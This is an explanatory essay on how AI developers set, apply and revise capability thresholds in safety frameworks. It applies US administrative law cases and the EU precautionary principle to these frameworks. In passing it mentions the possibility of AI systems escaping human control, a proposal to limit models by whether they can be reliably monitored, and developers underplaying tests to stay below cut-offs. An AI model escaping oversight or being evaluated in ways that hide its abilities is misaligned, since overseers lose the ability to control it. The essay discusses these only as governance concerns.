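# Procedural limits on setting and revising AI capability thresholds

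## What capability thresholds are and where judgement enters

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which stronger safeguards are required. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, restricted access, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. The companies that build the most capable models publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these in late 2023. More than a dozen companies had done so by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the large developers.

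For example, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the biological threshold called High when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do without the model, using the tools of 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders.

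Anthropic describes this as an if-then commitment: if a model passes a certain level of ability, stricter safeguards follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same term for safety frameworks in general. Such a commitment lets a developer avoid paying for heavy safeguards while its models are harmless and add them later without waiting for an attack. A model that reaches a threshold could help someone carry out an attack if it had no further protection, but this does not mean that an attack will happen.

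### Compute, risk and capability

Thresholds can measure things other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* distinguishes three main types of threshold.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that stands in for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Computation is easy to count, and so far more of it has tended to produce more capable models. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A small model trained heavily on virology could help the novice and stay under the threshold, while a much larger one with no useful knowledge of biology would exceed it. The Forum therefore recommends using compute thresholds at most as a first filter,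 to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm that is not to be exceeded. To use invented figures, a threshold for biology might be a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to an attack causing over a thousand deaths. Such a threshold is defined directly in terms of the harm people care about. Aviation regulators use limits of this kind for catastrophic failures per flight hour, and they have long records of failures to work from. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and attackers can adapt in ways that metal parts can't.

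Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than computation is, and developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a probability of mass death. The Forum gives these as the reasons why capability thresholds became the most common type. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve published policies in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) repeats that count. Companies probably also prefer capability thresholds because a risk threshold would require them to state publicly how many deaths they would accept, and at what probability.

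The drawback of basing thresholds on ability is that ability is only a proxy for risk. The same biological knowledge is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download and modify than in one behind filters and identity checks, but a threshold based on ability alone treats the two models the same. Meta's framework tries to address this with an outcome-based threshold, which starts from a set of intolerable outcomes and depends on whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. Other researchers would derive the capability threshold from a risk threshold.

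### The choices between a harm and a safeguard

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is better than any earlier model at explaining how to grow and handle a known pathogen. That fact leads to a stronger safeguard only after a series of choices, and competent people could disagree about each one.

The developer has to decide which harm counts. OpenAI reserves its framework for "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Lawmakers in California and New York set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. An attack with a known toxin that killed 300 people would count under the statutes but fall below OpenAI's definition. The lower figure brings in crude attacks that a novice might manage, while the higher one shifts the focus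 towards contagious agents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI only partial credit for its definition because OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to it.

The threat scenario, meaning who attacks and with what, comes next. One scenario is a novice using a known agent, and another is an expert team using a new one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers both, with separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons. OpenAI also covers both, with thresholds named High and Critical. Google DeepMind had a single level, for "low to medium resourced actors", and Anterola and colleagues find no equivalent there to the expert scenario. If the new model were useless to novices but a real help to a team of PhDs designing a new agent, it would come under the upper threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI but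 might meet no biological threshold at Google DeepMind.

Then there is the ability that would make the scenario possible. Anterola and colleagues break a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it, and evading detection. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

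where each p is the chance of getting through a stage given success at all the earlier ones. Take a simplified version with invented figures. Planning succeeds one time in five, acquisition one in ten, and production and release one in twenty, so the attempt as a whole succeeds once in a thousand. A model that made planning certain would raise this to five in a thousand. A model that made production and release certain would raise it to twenty. (A plain product understates the danger where an attacker can choose among several routes, since failure on one leaves the others open.) A developer who treats planning and explanation as the dangerous ability will worry about the new model now. Another, who thinks that hands-on laboratory skill is the real obstacle, may reasonably decide to wait.

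Judging whether a model has an ability requires an indicator, such as a test result or other evidence. Written question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests focus more on planning and parts of enhancement, and that there is no agreed way to test AI help with formulation or delivery. A model could also score well on the questions without helping novices in the laboratory. A trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model measures that help much more directly, but it is slow and expensive. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, reasoning that fixed tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious. That is a fair reason, but outsiders can no longer tell from its policy document which result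 would count.

Someone has to choose the cut-off at which a test result crosses a threshold, and for "assistance" that cut-off depends on a baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Microsoft and Amazon compare it with what is available now. If a rival has already released a model that teaches the same laboratory protocol, a new model can cross a threshold under the 2021 baseline but not under a current one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a moving baseline permits "risk creep", in which many small increases add up although none crosses a threshold. Vague qualifiers also cause difficulties. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, cites the complaint that observers could reasonably disagree about the meaning of "meaningfully improved assistance",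 a phrase from OpenAI's earlier framework.

Someone must then decide whether the model has reached the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment in most cases. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outside body could decide instead, and Anthropic writes that governance by third parties would probably be the best arrangement for the industry.

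Whoever decides also needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached High in biology, but treated it as High as a precaution. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A decision-maker who required proof would have had no grounds to demand the extra safeguards for GPT-5.

The consequences of finding that a model has reached a threshold vary just as much. The upper biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic both concern expert-level help towards new weapons, though their wording differs. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to share threat pathways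 and policy recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone. Deciding whether the safeguards, once built, are good enough for release requires a further judgement.

The last choice is when the threshold may change. A company can allow itself to revise the text whenever it learns something, or only at fixed times and never while a model is being tested. Under the looser rule, it can fix a bad definition quickly, but it can also change the definition just as a model is about to meet it. The stricter rule prevents that, but may leave everyone stuck for months with a definition no one believes in.

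### Setting, determining and revising

These choices belong to three acts that people often confuse. Setting a threshold means choosing the level of ability at which safeguards are required for any model. Making a determination means deciding, on evidence, whether a particular model has reached that level. Revising a threshold means changing the level or its wording, which changes the standard for every later determination.

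Anthropic set, applied and then revised its threshold for novel weapons. Before May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, for example expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.7 did not pass this threshold. In the same document, as Anterola and colleagues report, the company acknowledged that the wording, taken at face value, already fitted Opus 4.7 and many other models. It considered that reading too literal because it did not correspond to the risks the policy was about, and said it would probably change the text. On 26 May, it revised the threshold to cover models that can functionally substitute for the scarce experts, perhaps hundreds in the world, whose skill is currently the main barrier to such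 weapons.

Anthropic disclosed the mismatch itself, it kept the protections for the lower threshold in place, and the new wording is more precise than the old, so there is no need to suspect bad faith. Still, a determination that follows the purpose of the text rather than its literal wording has much of the effect of a revision, before anyone has approved one. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can ordinarily settle a risk assessment between them, but the Board must approve a change to the policy.

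A determination can also change while the threshold stays the same. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September, after more tests against the same threshold, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model "meets" it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself.

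OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and one suggested indicator is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Anews also reports that the proposal allows the limits to change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. Choosing an indicator does not settle what score is too high or who decides that a model has reached it.

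It is important for rule-writers to distinguish these acts because each can be used to achieve the same result. A developer who would rather not add a safeguard can set the threshold high, demand very strong evidence before finding that a model has reached it, or reword it. If a rule binds only one of these acts, the developer can still use another to avoid adding the safeguard.

The range of choices that a decision-maker may make without breaking a rule is called discretion, and in the biological example it is wide from beginning to end. Better science would narrow some of it, most obviously the choice of indicator. It would not settle how much harm a society should accept, and the Frontier Model Forum, speaking for the developers, concedes that this takes public debate. Regulators met the problem long before AI, under the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm may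 justify action before the science is settled. They attached procedural criteria to the use of that principle, and four of them could apply to capability thresholds:

- Proportionality: a measure must fit the chosen level of protection, meaning how much risk a society or organisation has decided to accept, and burden people no more than that requires.
- Transparency: the decision-maker must disclose the threshold, the evidence and the reasons for a determination.
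- Non-discrimination: comparable cases must receive the same treatment, and different cases different treatment, unless there are objective grounds to do otherwise.
- Mandatory review: the decision-maker must re-examine a measure at set times or after set events.

The question is whether these four criteria can limit the people who set, apply and revise capability thresholds, or whether a developer could satisfy them all and still put a threshold almost anywhere.

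## When a procedure limits discretion

The word "discretion" covers several kinds of freedom, and a rule may remove one while leaving the others. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated three of them in the 1960s, and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate them with a sergeant and a baseball umpire. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers has to use judgement, because nobody has told him how to measure experience. An umpire who rules that a runner reached base in time has the last word, even if he is wrong. Dworkin called both of these weak discretion. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men has strong discretion, because the order set no standard for choosing. Others can still criticise his choice as stupid or unfair, but not as disobedient.

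All of these apply to capability thresholds. An evaluator who asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" assistance is using judgement under a standard. A chief executive whose determination nobody can overturn has finality. The developer that wrote the standard had strong discretion, since no outside authority set the level for it. Strong discretion in writing a standard also tends to extend to applying it. If the same people may rewrite the standard whenever it becomes awkward, it constrains them only as much as they want it to.

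Kenneth Culp Davis, an American law professor, asked in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) how to reduce the injustice officials do with this kind of freedom. He proposed confining the freedom by setting its outer limits, structuring it by controlling how officials use it within those limits, and checking it by having someone else review the result. Requiring officials to publish their reasons is one way to structure it. For an AI developer, a ban on releasing any model at High without misuse filters would confine discretion, a duty to publish test results would structure it, and an outside auditor would check it. Davis wanted the optimum amount of these controls, which he distinguished from the maximum.

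### Three questions to ask of a procedural rule

Substantive limits, such as a ban on releasing a model without filters, restrict what someone may decide, while procedural limits, such as a duty to publish the evidence thirty days before release, restrict how they decide it. Procedural limits are attractive here because people who disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree that a developer should show its evidence. But a developer can complete every step and then do what it already intended to do.

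Davis's definition of discretion suggests how to find out. On his account, an official has discretion whenever the *effective* limits on his power leave him a choice, so a limit that exists only on paper takes nothing away. Whether a procedural rule is an effective limit depends on three questions:

- Does the rule exclude any choice?
- Can an outsider detect a breach?
- Does a breach have a consequence?

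If a developer promises to "consider all relevant evidence" before it determines whether a model has reached a biological threshold, it can consider the evidence and then decide either way, so no decision would break the promise. A promise not to release any model that scores above 60% on a certain test does rule something out, but if the developer keeps the scores secret, only employees would know about a breach. A promise to publish a risk report on the day of each release is much easier to police, since anyone can see that a report is missing. But if the developer loses no money, customers or reputation when it skips a report, it can skip the next one too.

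Detection and consequence work together. Let *d* be the chance that outsiders detect a breach, *c* what the developer loses if they do, and *g* what it gains by breaking the rule. A developer that cares only about its own interests will keep the rule only if

d × c > g.

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model a month early is worth $200 million and outsiders would notice one breach in ten. The loss from being caught would then have to exceed $2 billion to deter a breach. If outsiders would never notice a breach, or if being caught would bring no loss, any gain makes a breach worthwhile. If the rule excludes nothing, there is no breach to detect.

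Rules that are secret or that nobody can enforce are still worth having, since plenty of people keep unenforceable promises and a conscientious company can follow even a secret rule. But such rules guide only people who already want to follow them, and the reason to limit discretion is that the decision-maker may one day not want to. A rule can also pass on all three questions and still be bad if it excludes the right choice.

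### How American courts review an agency's reasons

American courts have enforced procedural rules against government agencies for decades. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and two Supreme Court cases explain most of what that means.

In the earlier case, *State Farm*, the traffic safety agency had withdrawn a federal requirement that new cars have automatic seatbelts or airbags. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1983 that withdrawing a safety standard gets the same review as making one, and that the agency had not given an adequate basis or explanation for the withdrawal. The agency had to consider the matter further, or else keep or amend the standard in a way that its own analysis supported. According to Pierce (2026), the agency lost because it had not considered an alternative to full withdrawal and had relied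 on a factual finding inconsistent with the evidence in the record.

The agency could still have won on a second attempt. In his partial dissent in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. of United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, Rehnquist wrote that the agency had given no explanation for dropping airbags, but that it could still withdraw the whole standard if it gave a rational one. He also considered a change of administration a reasonable ground for an agency to reassess its rules.

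Lawyers disagree about whether this kind of review is really procedural. McKarcher (2012) treats the Supreme Court's "hard look" in *State Farm* as substantive because it goes beyond the agency's procedures to the policy itself. On this view, a judge who asks whether the reasons fit the evidence is partly judging the decision. This overlap helps limit discretion, because a duty to give reasons that fit the evidence rules out every choice that lacks them. The agency still needs legal authority, and Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must settle whether the agency had the power to act before it looks at the agency's reasoning.

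The later case concerns a change of policy by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. For years the Commission had not acted against isolated expletives on television. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, it declared that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to two earlier Fox broadcasts but imposed no penalty. A court of appeals set that decision aside because the Commission had not shown why its old reasons no longer held, or why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one.

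In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices reversed that decision and set out what an agency must do when it changes policy. The agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, and it may not depart from a policy silently or disregard rules that are still in force. The new policy must be lawful and supported by good reasons, and the agency must believe it is better, but the agency need not convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

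This is a fairly weak requirement. In 2009, a writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, predicted that it would help the Obama administration. He thought agencies should have to explain the change itself as well as the new policy, but conceded that this might not add much of a burden.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Fox* also reasoned that a court may overturn an agency's decision for lacking data the agency could readily obtain, but not for lacking data that nobody could obtain. For example, nobody can run a study that exposes some children to swearing for years and shields others from it. The same distinction is useful for capability thresholds, because a developer can obtain results from trials with novices but not statistics on attacks that haven't happened.

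These doctrines bind agencies, not companies. If an American regulator set capability thresholds and then quietly ignored its own definitions, an affected developer could challenge it under *Fox*, but nobody can use the Administrative Procedure Act against a developer that does the same. If Anthropic were an agency, a court could have ruled either way on its determination on Claude Opus 4.7. The company was open about departing from the literal wording of its threshold, which counts in its favour, but that wording was still in effect.

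### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

*MetLife* is a close legal parallel to a dispute over a capability threshold. The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a group of American regulators that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. It can designate an insurer or other non-bank company as systemically important if the company's financial distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Federal Reserve then supervises the company, which has to meet stricter standards.

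In 2012 the Council published guidance on how it would make these decisions, using six categories. It would consider a company's size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over its role) to assess how much damage the company's distress might do. It would consider leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. The Council also defined a "threat" as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy.

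The Financial Stability Oversight Council told MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in July 2013 that it was a candidate for designation. Over the next year the Council's staff met the company's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. After a hearing, the Council voted 9–1 in December 2014 to designate the company and gave it an explanation of about 300 pages. MetLife sued, and federal district judge Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

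She found that the Council had departed from its own guidance in two ways. It had used all six categories to judge the effects of distress and had never assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress. It had also not applied its own definition of a threat. The Council wrote that holders of $30.6 billion in certain MetLife securities "could sustain losses", but it did not estimate how large the losses would be or how they would destabilise a market. It refused MetLife's request to subtract $48.7 billion to account for collateral. The Council was free to change its approach, but it insisted right up to oral argument that it had changed nothing. It had therefore given no reasons for the change, which left it without a defence under *Fox*.

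Collyer also faulted the Council for refusing to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's view that cost was irrelevant to whether it should regulate power plants. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to fail, and the Council never responded. This part of the ruling is more debatable than the rest because the statute doesn't mention costs. It tells the Council to consider appropriate "risk-related" factors, and a court has to infer that these include costs.

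The answers to the three questions are mixed. The Council could still have designated MetLife, but its duty to follow the guidance or openly change it ruled out using a new method while claiming to use the old one. MetLife could detect the breach by comparing the guidance with the written explanation. It could not have done so earlier, because the first two stages of the Council's review were internal and MetLife heard about the process only at the third. The consequence was as severe as it could be, since the Council lost the designation altogether.

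But both detection and consequences depended on a rich company with a reason to sue. The statute gives designated companies the right to go to court but has no matching provision for a citizen who thinks the Council wrongly spared a dangerous company. This gap would be a serious problem for capability thresholds. A developer has a strong reason to contest a finding that its model has reached a threshold, while the people who would suffer from a mistaken finding that it has not may never hear of the decision. A review process that only developers can start would therefore tend to correct findings that are too cautious but not those that are too optimistic.

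The government made a similar complaint about the ruling. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said it left one of the world's largest financial companies with even less oversight than before the crisis, according to Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*. The National Law Review reported that the Treasury appealed. The district court's opinion remains influential, however, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) cites it as consistent with the Council's latest plans.

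Those plans are the latest of several reversals. In 2019 the Council replaced its 2012 guidance with a version that required a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of how likely a company was to get into distress. It dropped both requirements in 2023, then proposed restoring them in March 2026 in the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The proposal would also set a stricter standard for what counts as a threat, changing it from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to an impairment that could severely damage the economy. The Council was still working to finalise the proposal in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of a meeting that month. The Council has had to revise the threshold publicly and give reasons,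 but it has been able to move it a long way in both directions without any change to the statute's wording.

### The case for binding oneself in advance

If administrative law doesn't hold developers to their thresholds, they could still bind themselves, or a legislature could bind them. The argument for doing so has three premises. A developer that judges its own model loses money if it finds that the model has reached a threshold. The pressure to find otherwise is strongest when the developer is making that judgment. Other people make plans on the assumption that the developer will stick to what it published. The conclusion is that the developer should set the rules beforehand and make them hard to change.

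A developer has a clear conflict of interest because it both pays for the safeguards and earns the revenue from release. But a company with a motive to avoid a safeguard also has a motive to get around the rule that requires it. The Federal Communications Commission worried that if it automatically exempted isolated expletives, broadcasters could air them at all hours "one at a time". Similarly, a developer facing a fixed cut-off of 60% could try to stay below it by testing an early version of its model, or by making little effort to draw out what the model can do.

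The Commission chose to judge each broadcast in context. Broadcasters complained that "context" was a cover for unlimited discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this complaint, but it had some merit. A flexible standard is harder to game because it leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it, and with capability thresholds that is usually the party with the conflict of interest. A one-sided rule would work better. A score above the cut-off would always trigger the safeguard, while a developer whose model scores below it would still have to explain why the model is safe without the safeguard.

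Pressure at the moment of decision affects public bodies too. Four of the justices in *Fox* wrote that significant pressure from Congress had spurred the Commission's change of policy, and they did not think this made it unlawful. A developer with a finished model, impatient investors and a rival about to launch is less able to think clearly than it was a year earlier, although it knew less then. Anthropic later rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, and in 2026 it gave up its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

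Binding rules can reduce errors caused by commercial pressure, but they cause errors of their own when they become outdated. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer under pressure gets three determinations in ten wrong, while a year-old rule gets two in ten wrong. The rule is better, but if the science moves so fast that it gets five in ten wrong a year later, it has become worse than the pressured developer. The direction of the errors also matters. Commercial pressure mostly pushes towards releasing too early, whereas an outdated rule can err either way, and a needless delay usually does less harm than a catastrophe. This favours binding rules that someone has to re-examine before they become outdated.

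The premise about reliance has some support in law. Collyer noted that MetLife had relied on the Council's guidance for years, including in its submissions, before learning that the approach had changed. Governments may likewise put off legislation because developers have published thresholds, and a cautious developer may accept a costly safeguard because it expects its rivals to do the same. If the thresholds then change without warning, both will have acted on false assumptions.

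Procedural limits rely mostly on paperwork, which can take the place of judgement. The *MetLife* record was many thousands of pages long but contained no estimate of the losses that were supposed to threaten the economy. A developer could publish an equally long report on a model, full of test scores, without answering whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon. More procedure would not necessarily help, since people who have to fill in forms may come to see completing them as their job.

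The Council had a different complaint about procedure, arguing that MetLife's reading of the law would impose an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold and keep the Council from dealing with potential threats. This is a serious concern for anyone who favours precaution, because a rule that required a numerical probability of harm could have stopped OpenAI from treating GPT-5 as High in biology. But the Council itself had announced in 2012 that it would assess vulnerability. If it came to believe that such an assessment was falsely precise, it could have changed its guidance and publicly given that as its reason. Under *Fox*, a court would have had little ground to object, although the Council would still have had to address costs.

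## The precautionary principle and its procedural criteria

The Financial Stability Oversight Council did not want to wait for precise figures before acting on a possible threat to the economy. The precautionary principle is a general rule that takes the same approach to threats to health and the environment. Many treaties and statutes contain versions of it, which differ in how much evidence they require and who has to produce it.

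### Weak and strong versions

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Janssen and van Asselt call it the most commonly known statement of the principle. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) misquotes the "or" as "and", which would exclude any damage that people could later repair.

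Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, a government may not use uncertainty as a reason to wait. It may still do nothing because the damage would be minor or the measure would cost too much. Garnett and Parsons sum up weak precaution as "uncertainty does not justify inaction".

The usual example of the strong version is the Wingspread Statement, which a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under strong precaution, an activity stays forbidden until its proponent shows that the risk is nil or acceptable. A moderate version treats uncertainty as a reason to act once someone has established a sufficiently serious threat, and it keeps any restriction open to revision.

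Some statements of the precautionary principle are strong in only one respect. The annex to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) includes a 1990 declaration on the North Sea, whose signatories agreed to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". That is a very low standard of evidence, but it applied only to toxic substances that persist and build up in living things.

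Suppose a developer gets ambiguous results when it tests whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Under the weak version, the developer can't use the ambiguity as an excuse for leaving out misuse filters, although it can still object to their cost. Under the moderate version, the ambiguity and the possibility of mass death together justify the filters while testing continues. Under the strong version, the developer may not release the model until it shows that the model gives no dangerous help. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence fits the moderate version. Its later statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra is closer to the strong version, because treating a model as dangerous until tests clear it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

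### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong version forbids any course of action that might cause harm until someone proves it safe. But regulating and doing nothing can also cause harm, and nobody can prove any of these options safe, so the principle forbids them all. According to Sunstein, it appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

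For example, a developer might have a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Criminals might use it to break into hospital computer systems if the developer releases it, but hospital engineers might miss a flaw the model would have found if the developer withholds it. Requiring proof of safety doesn't settle which to do, because both options carry risk.

The legal scholar Noah Sachs replied in 2011 that the strong version is better understood as a presumption that new activities posing serious threats will be regulated, which their proponents can overcome with evidence. The presumption does not apply to the regulation itself, so there is no contradiction. Europe already treats medicines, pesticides and food additives in roughly this way. Companies must do the scientific work before they may sell these products, as the European Commission notes, and this has not stopped the development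 of new medicines.

Sachs's reply is logically valid, but it counts harm from a new product more heavily than harm from its absence. Patients can die waiting for a drug to be approved, and those deaths matter as much as deaths the drug causes. The unequal weighting needs a justification, and for some harms there is a good one. A developer that withholds a model today can release it next year, but it cannot take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This argument supports strong precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms, but gives much less support to a version of the principle that covers any harm.

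Garnett and Parsons cite other defenders who say that the lost benefits are hypothetical. This reply is weaker because the harms are usually hypothetical too. Garnett and Parsons also mention a study of 88 alleged false alarms, mostly American and European, which found that all but four were either real risks or still undecided. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the undecided cases could still prove to be false alarms.

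### The Commission's guidelines of 2000

The European Commission, the EU's executive, took a middle course in its guidelines. The treaty in force at the time required environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle but did not define it, and in April 1999 the member states' ministers asked for clear guidelines. The Commission's press release, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), said that recent events had damaged public confidence because decisions lacked full scientific support and their legitimacy was in doubt.

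It also wanted to prevent "disguised protectionism". A government that wants to shield its farmers from foreign competition may not be able to say so openly, but it can ban an import as a possible danger to health, because there is nearly always some scientific uncertainty to cite. Guidelines that required a government to treat comparable products alike and to weigh the costs of a ban would make this excuse harder to use and help the EU defend its own bans before the World Trade Organization.

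Under the guidelines, an authority first establishes whether it may invoke the principle, then decides whether to act, and finally designs a measure that meets certain criteria.

Invoking the precautionary principle requires identifying a potentially harmful effect of a product or process and obtaining a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. The evaluation must leave the risk too uncertain to determine, but still give "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effect would be inconsistent with the chosen level of protection. Scientists should report how reliable their assessment is and what remains unknown. A minority view deserves attention if those who hold it are credible.

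The European Commission wants scientists to attempt four steps in this evaluation, and applying them to AI shows how much it differs from the cases the Commission had in mind. For a model that knows a lot about biology, hazard identification would mean listing the weapons it might help someone make. Hazard characterisation would relate the amount of help to the amount of harm, much as toxicologists relate dose to effect. Appraisal of exposure would estimate how many people with bad intentions could use the model. Risk characterisation would combine these findings to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The second step is probably the hardest, since nobody knows how many deaths would follow from a ten-point rise in a model's score on a virology test. Under the guidelines, however, the lack of a dose-response relationship does not justify inaction.

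How much evidence is needed to invoke the precautionary principle remains unclear. *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges* (von Schomberg, 2006) excludes purely conjectural dangers and leaves those with well-understood effects and calculable odds to ordinary risk management. The principle applies where the effect is known but its probability is not, as with antibiotics in animal feed, or where scientists disagree about what the effects might be. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, biotechnologists reasoned from ordinary plant breeding and ecologists from species that had become pests in new environments, so the two groups relied on largely different evidence.

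AI-assisted biological attacks resemble the antibiotics case, because the harm is easy to describe but its probability is hard to estimate. The possibility of AI systems escaping human control is more like the dispute over crops. A developer could call it conjecture and never reach the later stages of the guidelines, so the decision about what counts as conjecture matters a great deal.

Once the conditions hold, the authority may do nothing, fund research, warn the public, issue a recommendation or pass a binding law. The European Commission calls the choice of whether to act an "eminently political decision" that depends on the level of risk society finds acceptable. Scientists can estimate a risk, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide whether other people should bear it.

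If it takes a measure, six criteria apply:

- Proportionality: the measure must fit the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk.
- Non-discrimination: the measure must treat like cases alike.
- Consistency: the measure should resemble those already in force in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.
- Examination of benefits and costs: the authority compares action with inaction, in the short and long term, and looks beyond economic effects.
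- Review: the authority re-examines the measure in the light of new scientific data.
- Responsibility for evidence: the measure can assign someone the job of producing the data for a fuller risk assessment.

The body of the communication lists five general principles and deals with the sixth separately, under the burden of proof. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, follows that arrangement. The five principles apply to risk management in general, so an authority that invokes precaution must still follow them.

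Transparency is not one of the six criteria, but the European Commission asks for it throughout the procedure, along with the involvement of all interested parties as early as possible. It particularly insists on "a maximum of transparency" when an authority decides whether to wait for more data. This matters for capability thresholds because the six criteria apply to measures. A developer that finds its model below a threshold takes no measure, so only the demand for transparency would still apply to it.

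The comparison of action with inaction largely answers Sunstein's objection that the principle leads to paralysis, because an authority that has to consider the harm on both sides can choose the lesser one. The Commission adds that public health should carry more weight than economic considerations, but it does not say how much more. The guidelines therefore leave the final balance to judgement, which brings back much of the discretion that a strict rule would have removed.

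### The missing level of protection

Proportionality and the test for invoking the precautionary principle both depend on the chosen level of protection. If nobody has stated that level, it is hard to show that a measure is too strict or too lax. The EU treaty specifies only that it should be "high". Von Schomberg observes that authorities hardly ever define it in numbers, and that under serious uncertainty they can't. In his view, the principle changes the procedure a government uses to pursue its level of protection, but not the level itself.

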